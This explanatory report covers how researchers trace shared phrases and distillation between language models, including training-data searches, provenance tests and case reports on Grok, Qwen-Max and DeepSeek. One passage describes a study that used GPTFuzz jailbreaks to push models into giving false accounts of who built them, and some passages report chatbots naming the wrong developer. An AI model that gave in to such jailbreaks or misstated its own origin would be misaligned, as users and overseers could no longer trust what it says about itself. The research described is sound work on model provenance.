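Accidental errors can also serve as canaries. In November 2022, a Russian chemist using the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus pointed out that a published paper contained the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers problems in scientific publishing, reports that the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found the phrase in several other papers, mostly with authors from Iran.

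Magazinov also found a possible source, a 1959 article printed in two columns. The word "vegetative" in one column was level with "electron microscopy" in the other, and software that read straight across the page would have joined them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced the scanning error to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

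A second apparent source of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a pair of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, which used it in English captions and abstracts, apparently because of a translation error. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and the intended term was probably "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. The same nonsense phrase seems to have arisen twice from unrelated mistakes. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers. One journal's editor defended it as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but the publisher later issued a correction.

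Snoswell and colleagues tested models for the nonsense phrase by giving them extracts from the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. After comparing what was known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase had most likely entered through Common Crawl.

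A model would be very unlikely to invent this phrase, so its presence in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is good evidence that both companies' training data contained it. It is much weaker evidence that both contained the same document, because one model could have learned the phrase from a scanned article and the other from an Iranian paper. Magazinov also suspected that AI had written some of the later papers, in which case the phrase could have spread by indirect distillation.

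The evidence for Common Crawl is suggestive. GPT-3 trained on Common Crawl data and GPT-2 did not, but GPT-3 was also more than 100 times larger. Carlini and colleagues showed that larger models memorize more even when the training data are the same, so the difference between the two models could reflect their size as well as data.

Nobody has suggested that a rule required either company to train for the phrase, and such a rule is hard to imagine. Unrelated models can evidently share specific, strange wording without any training requirement.

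### Searching the training data

If the training data are public, researchers can look for a phrase directly. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for text matching a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how it works, using an answer about the singer Celine Dion as an example:

1. The tool divides the answer into tokens.
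2. Starting from each word, it finds the longest sequence of tokens that also appears in the training data.
3. It adjusts the ends of each sequence so that they do not cut a word in half.
4. It discards any sequence that lies within a longer one.

The search is fast because the tool uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. In the Dion example, the tool found "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne" as separate matches. If the complete sentence had appeared in the training data, the tool would have returned one longer match, so the model seems to have combined phrases from its training data.

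The same kind of search could list every document in an open model's training data that contains "vegetative electron microscopy". Researchers could then see whether those documents include the scanned articles, the Iranian papers or later discussions.

Searching the training data can also show that a passage is absent, which tests on a model's output cannot do reliably. Before its coin-flip experiment, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of at least 40 words with documents that were supposed to be new. It found 156 documents with such overlaps and replaced them. The search could still have missed paraphrases and shorter overlaps.

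OLMoTrace has the same weakness because it looks only for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code after renaming the variables. The new names broke the matches into short fragments that many files shared, so for longer extracts the true source no longer ranked first. Even an exact match shows only that the text was available during training. The model may have learned the same words from another document or produced them without memorizing any one source.

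Outsiders can't search the training data of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released it. Snoswell and colleagues add that Common Crawl runs to millions of gigabytes, too much for most researchers outside large technology companies to process, and that copyright takedowns have hindered attempts to reconstruct private datasets. Finding the phrase in Common Crawl would not show that either model was trained on it, since each developer filters the pages and may discard the relevant ones.

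People can easily mistake a plausible source for a proven one if no one has searched it for the matching output. Toback's *Dreaming in Watermarks* describes ChatGPT and Gemini producing the same picture with the same watermark from the same prompt. The post attributes this to LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned images, but does not report finding the picture there. Even if someone did find it, they would still need evidence that both companies had used LAION or another collection containing the picture.

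### Knowing a phrase and choosing it

Shared training text can explain why two models are able to produce the same phrase, but not why they both use it instead of others they could produce. Snoswell and colleagues gave models the words that precede "vegetative electron microscopy". A model that completes the phrase from those words may still recommend scanning electron microscopy to someone who asks how to photograph a cell.

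A training requirement could change which phrase a model chooses without teaching it anything new. US models can recall phrases from Chinese state media, but this alone does not show that anyone trained them to use those phrases. To test whether a model prefers a phrase, a researcher would have to ask an ordinary question that does not supply the phrase's opening words, then compare the phrase's probability with that of other suitable answers.

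## Tests for distillation and model descent

A developer can build on someone else's model by training its weights further, which makes the new model a descendant of the old one. The developer can also distil the old model into a different one, which doesn't require access to the old model's weights. Many models have a parent of each kind. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text from R1 (Jang, Kim et al., *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, 2026). A provenance test checks whether one model comes from another, and its result is easy to misread unless we know which kind of parent it is meant to detect.

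### Comparing matches with those of unrelated models

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining did, so a descendant should still choose many of the same words as its parent. Unrelated models often agree too, so Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measured the baseline with a set of unrelated models, called control models. Their test for descent has five steps:

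1. Choose up to 3,000 short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Collect the next token from the suspect, the suspected parent and every control model.
3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the suspect matches each of the others.
4. For each control model, run a z-test, which checks whether the suspect matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches that control.
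5. Conclude that the suspect is a descendant only if it passes every comparison. A standard adjustment, the Holm-Bonferroni method, keeps the overall chance of a statistical false alarm at 5% or less.

If μ is the match rate with the suspected parent, c the rate with a control, m the average of the two and T the number of prompts, the usual form of the z-test is:

z = (μ − c) / √[2m(1 − m) / T]

Suppose the suspect matches the suspected parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 500. Then z is about 4.5, and a gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a million. If the suspect matched the suspected parent on only 520, z would be about 0.9, which is not significant.

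The test needs only the models' answers. Nikolić and colleagues tried it on a collection of 100 public models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and another of 531 smaller public models. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones (its recall). When the investigator suspected a particular parent in advance instead of searching all the candidates, precision was close to 100%.

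On the smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the test's recall from 56% to 77% but lowered its precision from 95% to 92%. Precision can fall because more prompts make smaller gaps significant. In the invented example, a gap between 52% and 50% is not significant with 1,000 prompts, but with 10,000 it gives a z of 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.002. Such a gap may be real and still not come from descent, because two models with similar training data also agree unusually often.

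The choice of control models affects the result even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. If the suspect and its supposed parent are both coding models and none of the controls are, ordinary agreement between coding models looks like descent.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example of this error. The research group EleutherAI trained two Pythia models separately, one on the Pile and the other on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. Given prompts from the Pile, the two models chose the same next token 79.8% of the time. One of the first model's actual descendants matched it only 77.1% of the time, and the controls matched it between 49% and 65% of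 the time. The z-test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two separately trained models, so an investigator would have wrongly concluded that one descended from the other. This is the most worrying kind of false positive for matches between commercial chatbots, because their developers draw on much of the same web text.

### Traces of another model's training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid that error by using the random order of each model's training text, which differs between separately trained models even when their data are identical. Models memorize passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The researchers compare this effect to a palimpsest, a parchment erased and written on again.

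The test takes a sample of the suspected parent's training passages and computes the log-likelihood of each one under the suspect model. It subtracts the log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model, as some membership inference tests do. It then calculates the rank correlation, ρ, between this difference and each passage's position in the suspected parent's training order. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model is independent of that training run, the expected correlation is zero, whatever the data contain.

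The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a great many passages. For n passages, the test statistic is:

t = ρ × √[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)]

A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages gives a t of about 1, which chance would exceed 16% of the time. The same correlation over a million passages gives a t of 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²².

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. In three of the clearest failures, the fine-tuning that hid a small model's origin also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. None of the six unrelated models gave a p-value below 0.1 with any of the Pythia training orders. The test also revealed a probable labelling mistake. EleutherAI describes a popular Pythia model as trained on the data without duplicates,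 but the model correlated with the order of the data with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

A good reference model greatly strengthens the evidence. For one Pythia model and 20 million tokens of text, the p-value was 0.21 with no reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and about 10⁻¹⁹ with a closely related Pythia model.

An investigator needs the suspected parent's training text in its original order, which commercial developers do not publish. A developer could run the test privately on a competitor's model, or disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result. The test also needs token probabilities from the suspect model, but it can estimate them from the model's text. Kuditipudi and colleagues still obtained a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B using three million passages and one sampled token for each. They estimated that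 testing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini would cost about $179 in May 2025.

They also developed versions of the test for text whose author is unknown, such as a series of social media posts. One version counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistently low p-values. Another repeats the end of the parent's training with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, this second version gave a median p-value of 0.0014 with 640 tokens, although results varied widely between trials.

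### Inherited wrong answers

Few outsiders have another company's training order, but anyone can collect a model's mistakes. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) named their test after the family trees that textual critics draw for manuscripts. Both rely on unusual errors that survive copying.

The test starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public exam set. The suspected parent answers each question four times, with the options rotated so that every answer appears once under each letter. Zhang and colleagues keep a question only if the suspected parent chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the rotations and an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, chooses it in fewer than half. They rank the remaining questions, favouring those whose wrong answer the suspected parent strongly prefers and the unrelated model rarely gives. The top 40 become the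 parent's fingerprint. The suspected descendant then answers these 40 questions in all four rotations, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the parent's mistakes.

Choosing the questions carefully makes it much easier to distinguish a model's descendant from a separately pretrained model. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answers as its descendant on 32 and as the separately pretrained Qwen3-1.7B on 21. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

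Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, of which 98 pairs were related. The test had an AUC of 0.967 and identified 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. A positive result at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 88, so it would raise the probability of a relationship from 1% to about 47%. The test also performed well when they changed the system prompt, added retrieved documents or altered the sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the only basis for an accusation.

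The same comparison showed that simple word matching can be sensitive to prompt format. Nikolić and colleagues' method had an AUC of only 0.556, barely better than guessing, when some models received plain text and others received the same prompt in a chat format. When every model received plain text, its AUC rose to 0.988, higher than Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma still found more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

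Stemma tests for shared weights. It requires token probabilities from the suspected parent but only text from the suspect. One Mistral model had been fine-tuned on a DeepSeek model's output, but Zhang and colleagues grouped it with the other Mistral models because its weights came from Mistral. So a correct result would not explain why this model shared a phrase with the DeepSeek model if it had picked up the phrase from DeepSeek's text.

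### One-word fingerprints and family trees

Answers to much simpler questions also carry information about a model's family. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin toss, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Each model usually answered each question 30 times in each language, and collecting all the answers cost $34.44. The paper uses the distribution of a model's answers as that model's fingerprint.

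Bruckner compared fingerprints using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Assigning each model to its nearest neighbour's family was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. In the one-word census, a model's closest match was a relative about as often. A test of whether two sets of answers came from the same model had false acceptance and false rejection rates of 7.3% each at the threshold where the two were equal. With about 120 requests, both rates were 10.6%.

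The fingerprint can expose a model sold under another name. One company's flagship model was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model by this measure. But in 10 of 34 comparisons, two hosting companies' versions of supposedly the same model differed more than different models typically do. A provider may have substituted or compressed the model, or changed the serving layer, but the one-word answers do not show which.

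*Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) uses an even less natural prompt, a single repeated token, and records the model's response for every token in its vocabulary. These responses identified the model's family 83% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

Bruckner also grouped the models into a family tree by repeatedly joining the two closest fingerprints and treating them as one. One could build a similar tree from the phrases that models overuse. But this procedure eventually joins all the models, related or not, so a branch alone is not evidence of descent. A tree also cannot show that a model got its weights from one parent and its style from another.

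The tests for descent require different kinds of access:

| Test | Needed from the suspected parent | Needed from the suspect | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Next tokens, plus those of control models | Next tokens | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Training text in its original order | Token probabilities, or many sampled tokens | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of over 40 descendants |
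| Zhang and colleagues | Token probabilities | Answers to 40 questions, four times each | 87.8% found at 1% false positives |
| Bruckner | One-word answers | One-word answers | Right family for 59.5% of models |

### Recognising a teacher from its text

If companies keep their weights private, a competitor is more likely to distil their models than to build on them directly. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a test for this. It compares a suspected student with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student that had not yet learned from the teacher. For a teacher's answer to a prompt, the score is:

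score = loss under the reference model − loss under the student

This is the calibrated score from membership inference with its sign reversed, so a positive score means the student predicts the teacher's text better than the reference model does. Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 0.90 under the reference and 0.70 under the student, while teacher B's have losses of 0.60 and 0.55. B's text has the lower loss under the student, but it also has the lower loss under the reference, perhaps because B's writing is simpler. A's score is 0.20 and B's is 0.05, so A is the better candidate.

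To check the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students of their own from four small models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each student on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, using one of two sets of mainly mathematical prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, using prompts that the student had not been trained on and its starting model as the reference.

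The method named the right teacher for all 19 students. Simpler methods depended heavily on who the teacher was:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B as teacher | Qwen3-8B as teacher | GPT-OSS-120B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of short word sequences (n-grams) | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Likelihood without a reference | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood relative to the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

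The first row is the most relevant for comparing chatbots by shared phrases. Counting shared word sequences identified every student of Llama but no student of GPT-OSS, although random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. An unusually recognisable style may explain the success with Llama. All 200 Llama responses that Rawat and colleagues checked used numbered "Step" headings, whereas "Let's solve this step by step" appeared in 33% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and "I've got this problem" in 17.5% of those from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview.

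A developer can remove such habits by changing the instructions it gives the teacher. When Rawat and colleagues gave Llama a special answer format before training students on its output, their method's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. The rate rose to 75% when they first showed the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers, so that the teachers imitated the student's format.

The researchers also counted how often the true teacher had the highest score on an individual prompt. If all K candidates were equally likely to come first, each would do so on 1/K of the prompts. A binomial test gives the probability of doing at least as well as the true teacher did under that assumption. With four candidates and 200 prompts, coming first every time has a probability of:

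(1/4)²⁰⁰, or about 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹

That is the lowest p-value they report for their own students, and the highest is below 10⁻⁷⁰. These p-values rule out a random ranking, but almost any systematic resemblance between a student and a candidate teacher would also make the ranking non-random. If the true teacher were missing from the list, a candidate with a similar style might also come first on nearly every prompt.

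The method also worked on public models. It picked DeepSeek R1 as the teacher from ten candidates for all seven students. DeepSeek had distilled six of them, and other researchers had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's output. However, the method depended on R1's written reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. On one set of prompts, R1's responses averaged 5,086 words with the reasoning and 284 without it, so most of what the students had imitated was missing. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning or none at all, so the method may fail to identify them as teachers.

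The score in Rawat and colleagues' method uses token probabilities from the student and the reference model, but only text from the candidate teachers. An outsider could therefore use the method to test whether an open model learned from Claude, but not whether Claude learned from another model. The paper says the method needs only "black-box access", which usually means seeing only a model's answers, but its formal description assumes access to the token probabilities of the student and the candidate teachers.

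### Naming a candidate and detecting distillation

A method that picks the best candidate from a list will always pick one, even if the student had no teacher or its teacher is not on the list. The method chose correctly for all 19 students, which shows that it can identify the teacher when the teacher is listed. To detect distillation, it must also be able to reject every candidate.

Rawat and colleagues test for distillation using the margin, the difference between the two highest average scores. In the example with teachers A and B, it is 0.20 − 0.05, or 0.15. They report distillation only if the margin is significantly above a threshold on both sets of prompts and both sets point to the same teacher. They also correct the p-value for having picked the leading candidate from a list.

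Setting the threshold requires students whose teachers are known. Rawat and colleagues therefore tested the method with each student's true teacher on the list and again with that teacher removed. With a threshold set from other students of the same teachers, the method detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students and matched no student to a wrong teacher when the true one was removed. The six students it missed were all trained from Llama 3.3 70B, whose signal was much fainter.

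The results were worse when the researchers set the threshold without using any students of the teacher in question. The method again detected 13 of the 19 students, but it now named a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 when the true teacher was missing from the list. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is then (13/19)/(5/19), or 2.6. If the true teacher had a 50% chance of being on the list, a positive result would raise that probability only to 72%. Nineteen students of three teachers are too few for a precise estimate, but an investigator with an unfamiliar teacher would have to set the threshold this way too.

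The method detected six of the seven public students, and it produced no false detections when the researchers removed R1 from the list. In these tests, they set the threshold for each student using the other six students of R1. When they instead reused a threshold from their own students, the method decided correctly in only 15 of 28 cases, little better than chance. The negative cases in all these tests were students whose real teacher had been left off the list, so the false detection rate for models with no teacher remains unclear.

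Jang and colleagues also found that the method of Rawat and colleagues depends on the choice of reference model. They tested 12 public models that other developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. On mathematical prompts, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 when the reference model predated the distillation. It identified only three when the reference was itself an R1 student, because the subtraction removed most of what the models had learned from R1. Even with the earlier reference, it identified none of the 12 on one set of conversational prompts and four on another. Most shared phrases that people notice in chatbots come from conversation, where this method has so far performed poorly.

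### Comparing sentence patterns

Jang and colleagues' own test, SCOUT, uses only text and does not need an earlier version of the student. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so "the cat slept" becomes "determiner, noun, verb". It then counts sequences of three to five labels, averages the counts across many answers from each candidate teacher, and discards the 15% of sequences that vary least between candidates.

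The test then measures how close the student's answers are to each candidate teacher's profile and compares the candidates. A teacher with a very ordinary style would be close to every model, so only unusual closeness counts as evidence. If the leading candidate is not far enough ahead of the next, the test does not identify a teacher. Jang and colleagues point out that the student may still have learned from one of the candidates, even though the evidence doesn't support any of them.

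SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models on each of four sets of prompts, two mathematical and two conversational. It correctly found that the two original Qwen models had not learned from R1. R1's sentence patterns appeared during supervised fine-tuning and remained after later preference training and reinforcement learning. Since every student in this part of the study had the same teacher, SCOUT may be less accurate for teachers with less distinctive writing.

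*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports a similar result for a GPT teacher. Two students, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B, produced text that the paper's test attributed to the GPT family. Stemma would look for the same students' parents in the Qwen and Llama families. The two answers would not conflict, because the first concerns the style the students learned and the second concerns the weights they started with.

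### Findings on QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They call the results a "preliminary exploration" that cannot support definite conclusions, because real models may have several teachers, which may have learned from one another. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, and OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI and Apple supported the research with gifts. OpenAI has an interest in the results because one question was whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models.

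The clearest result is that Alibaba's QwQ-32B, compared with QwQ-32B-Preview, had moved much more towards DeepSeek-R1 than towards any other candidate on both sets of prompts. Rawat and colleagues say this raises the possibility that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs. The timing is consistent with this, since Alibaba released the preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March. However, indirect distillation from R1's text on the web, or another teacher that influenced both models, might produce the same ranking.

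For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, which is a serious weakness because the method is sensitive to a poor reference. In one experiment with a Llama student of GPT-OSS, replacing the instruction-trained reference with a base model reduced accuracy from 100% to zero.

A second clue to o1's influence is the use of unusual characters, such as special symbols and bullets, which o1 and o3 produce more often than other models do. The researchers scored o1's text once with these characters intact and once with each replaced by a plain-text code. A model that has learned o1's habits should predict the original version better, relative to its reference. The difference in loss was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students the researchers had trained on o1's output, and at most 0.037 for nine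 models not thought to have learned from o1.

DeepSeek-R1's difference was 0.937, more than ten times that of the known students. This could be a sign of o1's influence, but such a large difference is also a reason for caution, because a newer model may handle unusual characters much better than an old reference does, regardless of its teacher. Rawat and colleagues treat the difference as a cue but not as sufficient evidence.

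GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, is the hardest case to interpret. No suitable earlier version existed, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model, as the reference, though they said it was unlikely to be reliable. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. This could mean that OpenAI distilled Chinese models, but the same resemblance would appear if those models had learned from o1 and OpenAI had also trained GPT-OSS on o1's output. o1 itself ranked low, perhaps because OpenAI hides its full reasoning. The character test was positive for both GPT-OSS models, which fits a shared connection to o1, but Rawat and colleagues consider the conclusion "highly uncertain".

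### The effect of an intermediate teacher

The GPT-OSS result shows how distillation between teachers can mislead a test. Suppose that company B distils company A's model, and company C then distils B's. C's model may resemble A's even though C never used it. Let the three candidates' scores for C's model be 0.20 for B, 0.16 for A and 0.04 for an unrelated model. With the threshold of 0.067 that Rawat and colleagues calculated from their own students, the result depends on who is on the list:

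| Candidates | Leading candidate | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and the unrelated model | B | 0.04 | No detection |
| B and the unrelated model | B | 0.16 | B named correctly |
| A and the unrelated model | A | 0.12 | A named, although C never used it |

Including both A and B weakens the evidence for the real teacher because the two models are so similar. Leaving B out leads to a confident accusation that C distilled A. An investigator who suspects A should therefore include every available model that may have learned from A, and treat a group of similar high scores as evidence of a connection to the group rather than to its highest-scoring member.

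Rewriting makes the problem even harder. A developer may collect answers from A, have B rephrase them and train on the result. Rawat and colleagues do not know whether their method would then identify A, B or neither as the source. The answer probably depends on how much of A's style remains after the rewriting.

Even a correct result applies to the student model as a whole, so it does not show where a particular sentence came from. If a test using mathematical prompts shows that C's model learned from B's, the model may still have learned a matching political answer from another dataset, or C may have deliberately trained it to give that answer. To check, an investigator could ask the same political question of a version of C's model from before C used any of B's text.

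## Case reports of suspected copying

Most public accusations of copying began when someone happened to notice odd replies, not with tests that used control models and had known error rates. A few of these accusations can now be checked against court testimony and companies' records of their own traffic.

### Grok's refusal

In December 2023, a user of the social network X posted a screenshot of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refusing to answer because of "OpenAI's use case policy". xAI competes with OpenAI and had no reason to enforce its rules. The Hindu reports that other users then asked whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's code.

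Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally collected some of them. In his full statement, quoted in The Daily Dot, he called the problem very rare, promised to remove it from future versions and denied that xAI had used any OpenAI code.

Babuschkin was describing indirect distillation, which is plausible because people had been posting ChatGPT's refusals online for a year. But direct distillation could produce the same result. A developer that trained on ChatGPT's answers would probably try to delete those that mentioned OpenAI, as the Olmo team did with answers that named other developers, and would miss a few. The rarity of the refusals therefore doesn't favour either explanation. A screenshot also doesn't show how rare they were. If one reply in 100,000 cited the policy and Grok gave a million replies a day, users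 would see such a reply about ten times a day.

In April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted under questioning that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). TechRound, citing The New York Times, reports that Musk said AI companies generally distil one another and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology in training. Neither report specifies a version of Grok. The admission makes direct distillation more likely for the 2023 model, but xAI could have started distilling later, so Babuschkin's explanation may still be correct.

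Either way, the sentence probably came from a rule for OpenAI's chatbot and spread to a company that the rule did not cover. The name "OpenAI" revealed its origin. If Grok had refused in the same words but cited only "our use case policy", an outsider comparing the two chatbots could have wrongly inferred that both companies had adopted the same rule.

### Chatbots that name the wrong maker

Some chatbots name another company as their developer, which can be mistaken for an admission of copying. A language model has no record of who built it and gives whichever name its training and system prompt have made most likely. Much of the chatbot text on the web comes from ChatGPT, so a base model may continue "I was developed by" with "OpenAI" unless later training changes the answer.

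Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure distillation from such mistakes. They started with 50 prompts about a model's team, partners, industry, technology and location. A program called GPTFuzz combined these with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's training, and kept revising the ones that worked. GPT-4o-mini compared each reply with known facts about the model. The score was the share of attempts that succeeded, by three definitions:

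- The loose score counted any contradiction about the model's identity.
- The strict score counted only replies in which the model claimed to be another known model or to come from another known company.
- The hard score also required that the reply contain an identifying keyword and that the prompt contain none, so that the prompt could not have suggested the name.

Of the eight models in the main test, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3 scored 34% on the loose definition, 25% on the strict one and 7% on the hard one, so most of its suspicious replies failed the check against hints in the prompt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their jailbreaks used role-play or strongly leading instructions, which could themselves cause a model to give a false identity.

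The strict scores also changed greatly with post-training:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation than finished ones. A simpler reading is that pretraining supplied other chatbots' names and post-training taught each model its own. The researchers themselves say models are likely to pick up other models' outputs from public web data. Post-training can't change whether a base model learned from such text, so a drop in the score from 21% to zero mainly reflects how well the developer taught the model its name.

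Microsoft's Phi-4 is a useful check because Microsoft deliberately trained it on text from OpenAI's GPT models, yet it did not have the highest score. Most of its replies named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, and Lee and colleagues did not count these as errors. They suspect that Microsoft carefully prepared the training data about the model's identity. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model, including Claude or Doubao, was not trained on another model's output.

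Qwen-Max's replies are harder to explain by web text alone. Its strict score was 25%, and 32% of the replies counted in that score referred to Claude, or about 8% of all attempts. In one, it refused to play a character called DUDE and described itself as "created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". Claude used the same description when it refused a similar request. The open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT, and they almost never did so after post-training. Because Qwen-Max is a finished model, its specific association with Claude suggests that Claude's answers entered its post-training data. Alibaba could have collected them from Claude or used a dataset compiled by someone else.

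Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distilling Claude, but the accusation concerns Claude models from 2026, more than a year after Lee and colleagues' tests. It makes their suspicion about Qwen-Max more believable but does not confirm it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) suggests another reason a model may seem to name the wrong maker. According to the report, the Chinese company Moonshot served Claude to some users in place of its own model, Kimi, and kept the exchanges for training. A user who asked the model who built it might have received Claude's correct answer and taken it for Kimi's. To rule this out, an investigator would have to run Kimi's weights outside Moonshot's service and ask the same question.

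### Similarity to GPT-4o

Lee and colleagues also asked an AI judge to rate how closely models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o's August 2024 version, from 1 for very different to 5 for almost identical. Separately, they measured how many two-word sequences the answers shared. The two measures disagree about which models look most like GPT-4o:

| Model | Judge's rating | Overlap of two-word sequences |
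|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.72 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |

Phi-4, the known student of GPT-4o, shared more word pairs with GPT-4o than an earlier version of GPT-4o did. DeepSeek-V3's overlap was close to that of Doubao and Llama, which the researchers considered less distilled. The judge rated DeepSeek-V3 as more similar to GPT-4o than Phi-4 was, perhaps because the rating gave more weight to content and structure, where capable models tend to agree even without copying.

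A second set of ratings is a stronger reason to doubt that the judge was detecting distillation. On mathematical problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek denies copying. A later version of o1 itself scored 4.50. But six models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1 scored lower for similarity to R1, between 3.24 and 3.78.

The researchers tested their rating by fine-tuning a Qwen model on the evaluation data. The model's score rose with each of three passes, from 3.55 to 4.22 on one set of prompts. This shows that the rating responds when a model learns particular answers, but not that it can detect a teacher from answers to new questions, as an investigator of a commercial model would need to do.

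### DeepSeek's change of vocabulary

In May 2025, DeepSeek released an update to R1 that seemed to write less like OpenAI's models and more like Google's Gemini. Sam Paech, who maintains the EQ-Bench writing tests, found the change by having models write fiction and recording the phrases each one overused. He then used those phrases to build a family tree of the models. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) reports Paech's conclusion that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini as a source of AI-written training data.

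Like Rawat and colleagues, Paech could compare the model with an earlier version, and gradual convergence does not easily explain a sudden shift towards one company's style. But DeepSeek's model could have learned Gemini's phrases from someone else's dataset or from an intermediate model, without DeepSeek querying Gemini.

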